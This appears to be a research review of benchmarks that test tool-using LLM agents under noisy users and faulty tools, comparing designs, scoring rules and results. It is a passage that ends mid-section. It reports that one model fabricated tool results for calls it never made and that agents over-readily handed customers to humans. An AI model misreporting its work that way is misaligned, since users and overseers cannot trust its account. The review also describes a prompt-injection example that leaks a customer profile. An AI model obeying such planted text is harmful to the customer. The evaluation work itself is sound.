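# Benchmarking tool-using LLM agents under user noise and tool noise

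## How tool-using agents are tested, and where noise enters

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software functions (tools) and, in many applications, by talking with a user. An airline's service agent might look up a booking, ask the traveller which flight she prefers and change the reservation. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a simulated environment and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Usually the simulated user makes a clear request and every tool works.

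Several research groups have begun to deliberately add noise to tests of tool-using agents. Some add user noise by making the simulated user vague, contradictory or prone to digress. Others add tool noise by making the tools fail, truncate their results or return wrong data. They then compare the agent's success rate with its rate in the clean condition, which uses the same tasks without added noise.

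### The parts of an interactive test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline, and its design has been widely copied. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both domains and adds technical support for mobile phones.

The airline version has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach it only through its tools, six that read it and six that write to it. The agent also receives a policy document with a few pages of rules, such as one that forbids changes to a basic economy ticket. The software enforces some of these rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself. For example, baggage allowances vary with membership status and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge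 for.

A second language model plays the customer. This user simulator works from a written description of who the customer is, what they want and how they talk. It receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it generates each message anew, so the wording varies between runs. In the phone-support domain, the simulated customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode itself, so it has to persuade the customer to do it.

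When the simulator ends the conversation, a grader decides whether the run succeeded. Yao and colleagues give a score of 0 or 1 for whether the final database equals the expected one, another for whether the agent's messages contain the required information, and multiply the two. In one of their retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will accept whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. A run succeeds if the bottle's return is the only change in the database and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in the agent's messages. This rule is quick to compute but is known to miss some policy violations. For example, an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation. For phone support, Barres and colleagues instead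 check whether the final state meets certain conditions, such as the phone having service.

Comparing databases works only if each task has only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore repeatedly tested each instruction on an agent and reworded it until they found no ambiguity left. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task that the agent rarely or never solved. This editing made the clean condition clear, and user noise undoes part of it.

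*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) has 400 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel. It uses dependencies among its 66 tools in place of a policy document. Because these composite requests can be satisfied in many ways, a language model grades the trajectory (the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results) against a list of criteria, and a run must meet all of them.

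### A baggage question

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) injects user noise or tool noise into tasks from these two benchmarks and from two question-answering datasets, while keeping each task solvable. It tests two dozen models on both the clean and the noisy versions.

Their appendix contains an airline case. A traveller with a lot to pack asks exactly how many suitcases the reservation allows. The agent looks up reservation WUNA5K, and the tool returns a record showing a route from Chicago O'Hare to Philadelphia, an economy cabin, a total of one bag and no bags that cost extra.

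The record does not quite support the obvious answer of one suitcase, because the allowance under the airline policy of Yao and colleagues depends on membership as well as cabin, and the record has no membership field. Its bag count looks like the number of bags already on the booking, not the number permitted. A careful agent would look up the traveller's profile and then apply the policy. The request requires no change to the database, so a *τ-bench*-style grader would have to rely on what the agent tells the traveller. Wang and colleagues give no expected answer for the case, so it serves best as an illustration of their noise types. It also shows that an agent can go wrong on a clear request with a working tool, even without injected noise.

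### Observations and actions

The benchmarks share a mathematical description, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has four parts that matter here.

- The state *s* is everything that is the case in the simulation: the contents of the database, plus the simulated user's instructions and the conversation so far.
- An action *a* is a tool call or a message to the user.
- An observation *o* is what comes back, either a tool result or a reply.
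- The transition is the rule that turns a state and an action into a new state and an observation, written (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*).

"Partially observable" means that the agent never receives *s* itself. In the baggage case, the state includes the traveller's membership tier, the action is the lookup, and the observation is the short record. A lookup changes nothing in the database, so the database is the same in *s′* as in *s*. The transition for a tool call is ordinary program code, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result, but the transition for a user turn is random because a language model samples the reply. Barres and colleagues need a two-player version of this formal model because their customers can act on the phone, but the four parts keep their roles.

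The agent chooses each action based on the history of its earlier observations and actions, so a false observation stays in that history and can affect every later choice.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of noise into this notation in *Learning to Act under Noise*, a paper on training that shares several authors with *AgentNoiseBench*. Before the run starts, they add user noise by changing the description of how the user interacts, but not the user's goal. This changes a hidden part of the state, but the agent sees only the resulting change in messages. During the run, they add tool noise by replacing the tool's result *o* with a perturbed version *õ*, so the transition becomes (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *õ*). For example, the agent might receive a record for WUNA5K that lists three bags while the database still lists one.

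That covers most tool noise, but not all of it. Suppose the traveller asks for a cancellation and the tool returns a "service unavailable" error. The request may never have reached the database, so that (*s*, *a*) → (*s*, *õ*). The booking then stands, and the agent should try again. Or the cancellation may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so that (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *õ*). In this case the fault changed only the observation, and a second attempt is pointless. If the request were a purchase, a second attempt could charge the customer twice. The error message is the same in both cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by reading the reservation again before it retries.

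For a lookup, it doesn't matter whether the call failed to run or ran but returned an error, because a lookup changes no data. For a write, the difference affects the score, because the grader compares databases. Retrying immediately fixes a write that never ran, but can leave the database wrong if the write had already gone through. Read literally, the formula of Chen and colleagues describes the second case, since it rewrites the result of a call that has already run. If a benchmark reports "execution failures" without saying which case it simulates, readers can't tell how the agent should have responded.

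### Attack, difficulty and chance

Three other things also lower an agent's success rate, and it is easy to take any of them for noise.

One is prompt injection, a deliberate attack in which somebody plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result, to make the agent act for the attacker. Noise has no such purpose. For example, one of the noisy records for WUNA5K includes a note that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free of charge, which is misleading but contains no instruction. An attacker would use the same field to tell the agent to send the traveller's profile to an outside address. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result might still believe the misleading note, and an agent that checks every fact might still follow the attacker's instruction, so resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. The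 two also need different scoring, because a plain success rate would count a run as good if the agent answered the traveller's question about suitcases correctly but leaked her profile.

Wang and colleagues blur this distinction slightly. They list "adversarial imperfections" among the things their framework measures, citing work on prompt injection, and they tune their noise generator to lower a strong reference model's performance as much as possible. This tuning probably makes the noise harsher than accidental noise would be, but the noise is still designed only to make the agent fail.

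Adding noise is different from making a task harder. In a noise benchmark, the goal, the starting database and the accepted outcome stay fixed while the messages or tool results change. Barres and colleagues instead vary the difficulty of phone-support problems by combining two to nine separate faults in one task. The two models they examined in detail (GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both of April 2025) fell to nearly zero success on problems that needed more than seven actions, even though no noise had been added. Noise can also lengthen a task, since the agent has to retry after an error or ask a question when a customer contradicts themselves. Noise and difficulty must therefore be distinguished by what the experimenter holds constant, rather than by how much extra work the agent has to do.

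A difficult user is a borderline case. Some of the phone-support tasks have a "hard" persona, a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and volunteers no information. Agents tended to do worse with her than with a patient office worker. Her manner counts as user noise by the test just given, because it changes neither the fault in the phone nor its remedy. But Barres and colleagues randomly assigned one persona to each task, so differences between the tasks could have affected their comparison. A noise benchmark avoids this problem by running the same task with and without the noise.

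Language models sample their words, so an agent can also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next by chance. Yao and colleagues measured this variation by repeating tasks with the same user description and database. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its rate of solving a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have occurred about 2% of the time, so the model evidently solved some tasks almost always and others rarely. This variation occurs in both the clean and noisy conditions, so a single failure after an injected error doesn't show that the error caused it. If an agent with a true success rate of 60% runs each of the 50 airline tasks once, sampling alone can give its overall score a standard deviation of up to about seven percentage points. To detect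 a smaller loss than that, experimenters have to run each task several times in both conditions.

### What a clean score leaves open

A clean benchmark does not show what an agent does after an error message in the middle of a booking, or after a customer has contradicted herself, because clean conditions never produce those interaction histories. Two agents could behave identically on every clean task but differently after the first failed call. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they tested OpenAI's o3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 (in its thinking mode). Both scored 0.70 on the clean *τ²-Bench* tasks, but under tool noise they scored 0.57 and 0.49, respectively.

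Testing an agent without noise is still useful, because an agent that cannot apply the baggage rules to a correct record is unlikely to manage with a damaged one. But reliability in use also depends on how often each kind of noise occurs and how the agent responds to it, and a test without noise measures neither.

Even the clean condition contains some user noise, part of it accidental and part intended. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations and found that the user simulator had made an error in 47 of them. In 13, the error was serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task. Users in *VitaBench* are impatient, anxious or indifferent by design, and they reveal some of their requirements only when the agent asks. The loss measured in such tests is therefore the effect of adding more noise to a baseline that already has some.

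## Injecting noise on the user's side

Experimenters can add user noise by rewriting the user's request before the agent reads it or by changing how the simulated user behaves during the conversation. Either way, the rest of the task must stay fixed, including the facts the user can supply when asked. A rewritten request can be the same for every agent, but changing the simulated user's behavior can expose some agents to more noise than others. For example, a simulated customer who gets angry at delays makes more trouble for a slow agent than for a quick one.

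### Rewriting the request

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, did the rewriting by hand for an early benchmark of unclear instructions, NoisyToolBench. To find out how requests go wrong, they showed ten volunteers 100 software tools and had each volunteer write an instruction for every tool, which gave 1,000 instructions. They then picked out the faulty ones and sorted them:

- 56.0% lacked necessary information, such as a request to set an alarm that gives no time.
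- 17.3% contained a mistake, such as a mistyped password.
- 15.3% asked for something that the tools could not do.
- 11.3% could refer to more than one thing, such as a film title that several films share.

They introduced these faults into 200 clear instructions from an existing dataset. For each altered instruction, they wrote the question the agent should ask, the user's answer and the tool calls that should follow. GPT-4o plays the user and checks whether the agent asks the expected question and then makes the right calls. It also counts needless questions, because an agent could otherwise do well by asking about everything.

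The user in NoisyToolBench only answers questions. In later work, *AgentNoiseBench* automated the rewriting, and other groups gave the simulated user its own habits.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite user messages. They fixed its prompt before testing any agents, so every agent gets noise from the same source. They distinguish five types of user noise and illustrate each by rewriting the traveller's question about suitcases.

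| Type | Definition | What changes in the suitcase request |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The instruction is underspecified or lacks explicit constraints | "Exactly" and the mention of a reservation disappear, and "the correct number" becomes "the correct information" |
| Inconsistent | Instructions conflict with each other over several turns | The traveller thinks the limit is either one or three suitcases, depending on the ticket |
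| Redundant | The instruction includes irrelevant context | The traveller asks for the number of suitcases three times |
| Topic drift | The user shifts the focus of the conversation | The traveller also asks about meals on long flights and about aisle and window seats |
| Boundary probing | The user deliberately tests the limits of the agent's knowledge | The traveller asks whether one suitcase too many would be acceptable, or how to avoid the fee |

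These examples are mild, and some don't fit their definitions. The "inconsistent" traveller is unsure rather than contradictory, and the "redundant" one repeats the relevant question instead of adding irrelevant context. The ambiguous request is hardly more difficult than the clean one, because neither includes a reservation number and the agent has to find the booking either way. If most of the rewritten requests were this mild, a small performance loss under "ambiguity" would be little evidence of how agents cope with very vague customers.

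It is also unclear how long the noise lasts. The formal description lets the generator rewrite the user's input at any step, and two of the definitions refer to several turns, but each of the five suitcase examples changes only one message. The duration matters for the tasks from *τ²-Bench* and *VitaBench* because they have a live user simulator. If the generator changes only the opening message, the simulator still has a clear description of the goal, and one good question from the agent removes the ambiguity. If the change goes into the simulator's own description, as in the training method of Chen and colleagues, the user can stay vague throughout.

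Wang and colleagues derived their five types of user noise from what they call large-scale logs of interactions between users and agents. They used manual annotation and frequency counts to select types that were both common and disruptive. They do not report whose logs these were, how many conversations they contained, how many people annotated them, how well the annotators agreed, how often each type occurred or how they measured disruption. The five types are plausible, but without frequencies nobody can weight the results to estimate how much an agent's performance would drop in ordinary use.

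Wang, Shi and colleagues do publish frequencies, but their volunteers wrote instructions for tools they had been given, whereas a customer starts from a problem and often doesn't know which tools exist. Real customers might therefore ask more often than the volunteers did for things the tools can't do.

### Changing how the simulated user behaves

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) let the simulator word its own requests and changed how it behaved. They defined four kinds of uncooperative behaviour, based on marketing research about difficult customers, studies of casual dialogue and real conversations with chatbots.

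- **Unavailable service.** Before the run, a language model adds three requests to the user's goal that the tools cannot fulfil. For example, the user wants a window seat on a train, but the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Tangential talk.** During the run, a language model invents remarks and questions that suit a randomly chosen persona, and merges them into the user's messages. If the agent ignores them, the user complains.
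- **Impatience.** The user may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure, or when the agent has all the information it needs and still hasn't finished. The probability rises with each such event, and after the first outburst the user remains cynical until the end.
- **Incomplete utterances.** The simulator either shortens a message to a few words, such as "Book train, 2", or cuts it off at a random point, as if the user had pressed "send" too early.

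A simulator playing a difficult user might never tell the agent what the user wants, and the agent would then fail through no fault of its own. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split the user's goal into separate pieces of information, and a tracker records after every turn which pieces the simulator has conveyed. If the simulator tries to end the conversation too early, the tracker makes it deliver the remaining pieces. When the simulator cuts a message short, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent, so the simulator has to mention it again. Another check keeps the simulator from leaving while the agent still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. After the run, a language model checks whether the simulator conveyed the whole goal, and the experimenters repeat any run that fails this check.

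Unavailable service is an awkward case because it changes the user's goal by adding three requests. The accepted outcome stays the same only because the agent cannot fulfil them and should decline. Topic drift and boundary probing in *AgentNoiseBench* also change the goal, by adding questions that the original user never asked.

Shim and colleagues tested five models on 89 tasks they built from MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of dialogues about booking hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis, and 157 tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out eight *τ-bench* tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because agents transferred far too readily when users were difficult. They ran each task four times and allowed the agent 30 steps. The table gives the success rates in percent.

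| Benchmark and model | Cooperative user | Unavailable service | Tangential talk | Impatience | Incomplete utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiWOZ: GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiWOZ: Qwen3-235b | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ: Qwen3-30b | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ: Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
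| *τ-bench*: GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| *τ-bench*: GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| *τ-bench*: Qwen3-235b | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| *τ-bench*: Qwen3-30b | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| *τ-bench*: Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangential talk lowered success rates the most. Its average relative drop (the loss divided by the success rate with a cooperative user) was 29% across all models and both benchmarks, compared with about 18% for incomplete utterances, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. Relative drops make weak agents look especially fragile, though. GPT-4.1-nano lost 43% of its success rate on *τ-bench* under tangential talk, but only about five percentage points. In two cells of the table, agents did two or three points better with a difficult user, which could easily be due to chance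 with this number of runs.

The transcripts suggest why agents failed. When users asked for unavailable services, several models repeatedly looked up the same tool documentation, apparently in search of a function that didn't exist. Qwen3-235b, by contrast, increasingly invented results for calls it had never made. Incomplete utterances did more harm on MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how each tool works, than on τ-bench, where the documentation is already in the prompt. On MultiWOZ, agents that received them were more likely to make up parameter names.

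Agents also caused some of their own problems. GPT-4.1-nano often ignored the user's small talk, so it received the most complaints, and many of its runs hit the 30-step limit. All five models apologised far more to impatient users, which used up steps and could provoke further anger. Service calls do go wrong this way, but it makes the agents harder to compare. Two agents in the "impatience" condition have not faced the same amount of impatience, so the difference between their scores reflects both how well they handle angry users and how often they anger them.

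When Shim and colleagues combined two user behaviours in tests of GPT-4.1-mini, the most robust of the models they tested, the joint loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses in ten of twelve cases across MultiWOZ and *τ-bench*. The exception on both benchmarks was tangential talk with unavailable services. On MultiWOZ, tangential talk alone lowered the model's score by 3.4 percentage points and incomplete utterances alone by 4.5, but the two together lowered it by 16.6, from 92.7% to 76.1%. On *τ-bench*, impatience with tangential talk lowered it by 11.7 points, from 45.5% to 33.8%, although the separate losses add up to only 6.4. A benchmark that adds one kind of noise at a time may therefore underestimate the loss when a user shows two kinds at once.

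The results of the same experiment depended heavily on how the simulator was built. Shim and colleagues also built a simpler simulator that only receives a description of the difficult behaviour in its prompt. With an impatient user who sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini solved 92.4% of the MultiWOZ tasks when the simulator used the prompt alone, but 80.1% when the additional modules produced the behaviour. The agent also did better with the prompt-only simulator in most other combinations. Language models tend to remain helpful even when asked to play an unhelpful customer, so a small loss under "impatience" can mean that the simulated user wasn't very impatient.

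### Personality scores as a scale of difficulty

Shim and colleagues switch each behaviour on or off, whereas *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users with numbers. Each user has a score between 0 and 1 for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The software converts each score into one of five phrases for that trait and adds the phrase to the simulator's prompt. For example, an agreeableness score below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and one above 0.8 becomes "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". Experimenters can add traits such as patience, and can draw hundreds of users from a normal distribution around a chosen mean, for instance to create a mostly disagreeable population.

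In principle, experimenters could use such a scale to measure how an agent's success declines as its users become more difficult, but Agarwal and colleagues have not yet done so. They tested a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2 with four personas on five tasks, 19 combinations in all. They did not vary one trait across its range while holding the others fixed. Instead, the personas differ in several traits at once. The impatient user has high extraversion and high neuroticism, while the aggressive one has low agreeableness and high neuroticism. The scale is also coarser than it looks, since a change within one of the five levels probably leaves the simulator's instructions almost unchanged.

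The user's personality clearly affected the conversations. When the task was to pay outstanding bills, the impatient user finished in 3 steps, while the anxious user kept asking for clarification and used all 15 steps allowed. Language-model judges scored completeness at 0.95 for the impatient user's run and 0.42 for the anxious user's. But when Agarwal and colleagues ran each combination another 16 times and checked whether the agent had reached the goal, it succeeded every time on this task, whatever the persona. The reruns used a stronger model to play the customer, which may explain part of the difference.

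*AgentWorld* also reports a large gap between personas that comes down to one successful run. On a task about refund eligibility, it estimates that the agent's probability of succeeding eight times in a row ranges from 0.23 to 0.50, depending on the persona. This estimate is the number of ways to choose eight of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose eight of all 16 runs, which gives 0.23 for 14 successes and 0.50 for 15. So far, *AgentWorld* offers a convenient way to specify difficult users, but little evidence that personality changes whether this agent completes its tasks.

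### Separating noise from difficulty

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on WildToolBench, their benchmark of 256 dialogues with four tasks each. No model scored above 15%. The researchers conclude that the real challenge for agents is the untidy behaviour of users rather than artificially complex tasks. To build the benchmark, they took patterns of behaviour from real user logs, then had language models draft the dialogues and human experts correct and rewrite them. They do not give the size or source of the logs.

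The dialogues have three features that the authors consider typical of real users. A single request may combine several simple jobs. Later messages leave out things the user or agent has already mentioned. The user also switches between giving tasks, answering questions and chatting.

The 15% refers to whole dialogues, in which the model must get all four tasks right. The best model by this measure, an early "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0, completed 14.5% of the dialogues but 61% of the individual tasks. A model with a 61% chance on each of four independent tasks would get all four right about 14% of the time, so the low figure is mostly due to requiring four successes. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

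Some of the remaining failure comes from task difficulty rather than user noise. Combined requests are harder because the agent has to plan more calls, even though the user states clearly what they want. The best model solved 57% of the tasks that needed one call and 40% of those that needed several. No model solved more than a quarter of the tasks that mix sequential and parallel calls. Omitted information is closer to user noise, since the user could have stated the same goal in a complete sentence. When the missing information was more than two turns back, every model scored below 50%.

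Comparing tasks by their position in the dialogue gives a rough estimate of how much omissions and changes of subject contribute to failures. The first task cannot depend on anything earlier, and the best model solved 78% of first tasks but only 50% of fourth tasks. If all four tasks had been as easy as the first, the model would have completed about 37% of the dialogues instead of 14%. By this estimate, omissions and changes of subject account for at most about 23 of the 86 percentage points between the model's score and a perfect one, and those 23 points include the effect of a longer conversation history. The estimate is crude because it treats the tasks as independent and because some first tasks already require the agent to ask for clarification.

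Accuracy also fell by up to 30% as the user switched more often between kinds of request. The paper notes that dialogues with many switches are inherently harder, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of switching from the effect of the tasks themselves.

Strict scoring lowers the results further. The grader compares each tool call with a list of permitted sequences, and a call that fits none of them ends the attempt. GPT-5 completed 5.9% of the dialogues, and redundant calls made up almost a third of its errors. Some of these may have been harmless lookups that a database comparison would have ignored. Yu and colleagues list a much higher score, 96.7%, for the same model on the phone-support tasks of *τ²-Bench*.

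WildToolBench has no clean condition, although its drafted dialogues could have served as one. Experts found the drafts too orderly and rewrote them, and Yu and colleagues report results only for the rewritten versions. In one draft, a user who had just asked about the weather in Beijing then asked, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed this to "How about Shanghai?" Both versions have the same goal and correct tool call, so any difference in success would be due to the omitted words.

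## Injecting noise on the tools' side

Tool noise is easier to control than user noise because every tool call passes through ordinary program code. Experimenters can therefore add a layer between the agent and its tools. This layer intercepts each call and returns the true result, an altered result or an error message. The agent receives only the reply, so it cannot directly tell an injected fault from a real one.

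### One intercepted call

The pseudocode below handles a single call. The agent supplies the tool's name and the arguments, and the experimenters supply a schedule of faults.

```
call_tool(name, arguments):
    count[name] = count[name] + 1
    fault = schedule.find(task, name, count[name])

    if fault is "blocked call":
        return error message            # the tool never runs

    if fault is "damaged call":
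        arguments = damage(arguments)   # the tool runs on the wrong input

    result = run(name, arguments)       # a write changes the database here

    if fault is "lost reply":
        return error message            # the write has gone through

    if fault is "altered reply":
        result = alter(result)          # remove, change or add fields

    return result
```

Suppose the agent looks up reservation WUNA5K. The layer counts this as the first use of the lookup tool and finds that the schedule calls for an altered reply. It runs the real lookup, removes the cabin class from the record and returns the rest. If the schedule lists only the first call, the fault is transient, and the agent gets the full record when it repeats the lookup. If the schedule lists every call, the fault is persistent, and the agent needs to get the cabin class another way, such as by asking the traveller.

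An agent can see a failure when a tool returns an error message, but a record with the wrong cabin class is a silent failure because it looks like any other record.

As in the earlier cancellation example, the agent can't tell from the error message whether the call was blocked or only the reply was lost, and retrying after a lost reply may duplicate a booking. A damaged call can also corrupt the database, since the tool acts on input the agent never sent. For example, the layer might drop the number of bags from a booking call, and the tool might then use a default.

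*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) returns an error in place of the first call's result and grades only the agent's next call, so duplicates don't arise. The noise generator in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang and colleagues) takes the tool's result as its input, which implies that the tool has already run and that any error message the generator writes represents a lost reply.

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that call tools by writing programs, doesn't state whether a failed call still takes effect. This could matter because some of its simulated tools send payments or book reservations. The paper places each fault where a retry recovers from it, which suggests that the failed call changes nothing.

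### The five types in AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* has five types of tool noise. The clean record for WUNA5K lists the route, an economy cabin, one bag in total and no bags that cost extra. The table shows what the agent receives instead.

| Type | Definition | Altered record for WUNA5K |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | A problem with the service prevents a valid response | No record, only a "service unavailable" error (HTTP 503) |
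| Incomplete | Data is missing or cut off | The cabin and the number of bags that cost extra are missing |
| Erroneous | The response contains wrong or inconsistent facts | The cabin is first class, there are three bags, and a flight number, HAT999, appears |
| Misleading | Unreliable content could lead the agent astray | One bag, plus a note that passengers on similar routes usually get free upgrades and can often bring extra bags without fees |
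| Redundant | The response contains too much irrelevant content | The record gains a user ID, a creation date in two formats, a log number and a debugging message |

Only the execution failure comes with an error message. An agent might notice that the incomplete record lacks a cabin if it has seen a full record before. The erroneous record looks as well-formed as the true one, so the agent can catch the mistake only by comparing the record with other information, such as the traveller's remark that she is flying economy.

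The examples don't separate the five types cleanly. The erroneous, misleading and redundant records also lack fields that the clean record has. The misleading one has no cabin, which the airline's baggage rules depend on, so an agent that gives the wrong allowance may have believed the note or guessed the cabin. The redundant record might even help, because it adds the traveller's user ID, which the agent could use to look up the membership tier that also affects the allowance. These are only illustrations, but they show that a generator that rewrites whole records can easily change more than it should.

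### Hand-written and generated faults

Wang and colleagues generate tool noise the same way they generate user noise, by giving a language model a fixed prompt. This works for any tool without new programming, and it produces faults that fit their context. For example, a note about free bags in the result of a baggage lookup is more likely to distract the agent than random text.

Even with a fixed prompt, the noise can vary because language models usually sample their output. Two agents that make the same lookup may receive different errors, one more harmful than the other. Running each task several times averages out part of this variation. Each altered result also requires another call to a strong model, and if the model writes the noise during the run, the experimenters can't inspect it before the agent receives it.

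Mao and colleagues instead use a short hand-written setting that names a tool, one of its functions and the number of the call that should fail. In one task, the agent must find recurring payments in a Venmo account. The setting pairs the function `get_transaction_history` with the number 1, so the first request for the payment history fails and the next one works. The agent gets no warning of this in the prompt or the tool's documentation.

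Faults of this kind add almost no overhead and are exactly repeatable. Because the layer counts calls to each function separately, every agent that requests the payment history encounters exactly one fault, whatever it did before. This works only if the fault occurs on the first call. If the fifth call failed instead, an agent that needed only three would never encounter the fault, and efficient agents would have an easier test.

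Hand-written rules work best for errors that look much the same everywhere, such as time-outs. Rules that produce convincing false records are harder to write, because the programmer has to know which fields matter for the task and which wrong values would be plausible.

A single announced error also seems to be a fairly weak test. Mao and colleagues injected such errors into 70 of their 240 tasks, and in one published example the error message includes an instruction to try again. When it could write its programs in a persistent notebook, GPT-5.4 passed 85.7% of these tasks but only 71.0% of the 100 main tasks, which had no injected errors. All three models in this comparison passed a higher share of the tasks with errors, with or without the notebook. Errors don't make tasks easier, so the two sets must differ in difficulty, and the comparison can't show how much the errors lowered the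 pass rate.

A compromise is to have a language model write the faults in advance and then replay them. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi et al., 2026) does this in its benchmark, ToolBench-X. A language model adds faults to each tool's code, and people review the result. During a run, a random seed, the task, the tool and the position of the call together determine whether a fault occurs, so another run with the same seed has the same schedule of faults.

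Zhou and colleagues also prepared part of their noise in advance. They used GPT-5-mini to paraphrase requests and tool descriptions, but had to switch to an older model, GPT-4o-mini, for typos because stronger models tended to refuse to add them or silently corrected them. Noise from a language model therefore needs checking even when the instruction is simple, and checking is much easier when the noise is generated before the test.

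### ToolBench-X

ToolBench-X has 1,106 tasks in areas such as shopping, health and public services. Each task has one correct answer, such as the total calories of several meals or a discount code that works at several shops. In 378 tasks, one tool's output feeds into the next. The tools are independent in 358 tasks, and the other 370 combine both patterns. About three quarters of the tasks use four tools.

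Tian and colleagues first had a language model write the tasks, the expected answers and working tools in Python. Because the answers came first, the prompt required the tools to reproduce them when given the task's inputs. The model then edited the tools to add one of five kinds of fault, which the paper calls hazards. The edited tools had to behave as before when the faults were switched off.

This process started with 2,610 candidate tasks. Automatic screening left 1,250, and five reviewers with doctoral training spent 800 hours reviewing them. A program also ran each task twice, once without the fault and once along the intended recovery route, to check that both runs led to the expected answer. The researchers repaired or replaced 110 tasks and removed 144.

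The table lists the five hazards, with the average success rate of the twelve models in the main test and the range from the worst model to the best.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | How an agent can recover | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or unit | Match the actual output to the documented fields | 42% | 29–52% |
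| Invocation error | Arguments get lost or changed on the way to the tool | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26% | 13–35% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid call but times out or crashes | Retry or use another tool | 33% | 18–46% |
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected format | Extract the value and restore the expected format | 58% | 33–75% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory evidence | Check that no source is missing, convert the results to one format and resolve contradictions | 32% | 14–46% |

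ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest overall score, 51.3%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%.

These scores don't show how much the hazards reduced performance, because Tian and colleagues don't report clean scores for the full benchmark. Agents had ten rounds per task and could take one action in each, so a task with four tools left about five rounds for recovery. A model might score poorly because it wastes rounds or struggles with the required output format, even if it handles faults well. The hazards are also hard to compare, since each task has only one hazard. Output drift may be the easiest to overcome, as the averages suggest, or it may have appeared in easier tasks.

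The paper also describes two scoring rules. In the main text, a final response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer, but in the appendix it must match that answer exactly, apart from spaces. The difference matters most for output drift, because that fault changes the format. Exact matching agreed with human judgement on 97 of 100 sampled tasks.

The clearest evidence that faults lower performance comes from a subset of 200 tasks on which Tian and colleagues tested five models both with and without faults. The models did roughly 35 to 50 percentage points worse with faults. Since the tasks were the same, the faults must be responsible for most of this gap.

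The researchers used the same subset to find out whether agents failed because they didn't recognise the fault or because they couldn't recover from it. After a failed attempt, the agent got a second chance under one of two conditions. In the hint condition, it received a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools. In the no-hint condition, it received ten more rounds and a record of its failed attempt.

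Hints raised the success rate by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while extra rounds alone raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is diagnosis rather than recovery.

This conclusion is plausible, but the prompts in the appendix weaken it. They allow an agent without hints at most one retry for each failed tool, so hints may also have given agents permission to keep trying. The prompts also allow hints that specify which inputs a call needs or tell the agent to convert a value to another form, which gives the agent part of the fix as well as identifying the fault. A fairer test would use hints that only name the fault and set the same retry limit with and without hints.

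### RobustBench-TC

Zhou and colleagues chose their faults from problems that software developers had already documented. Their benchmark is called *AgentRobustBench* in the full paper and RobustBench-TC in *When Simulation Lies*, the abstract of the same work for the ICML 2026 conference. It takes 199 short tasks from five older benchmarks and applies 22 kinds of perturbation, which gives 3,522 perturbed versions. In each task, the agent receives one request and has to make the right tool call.

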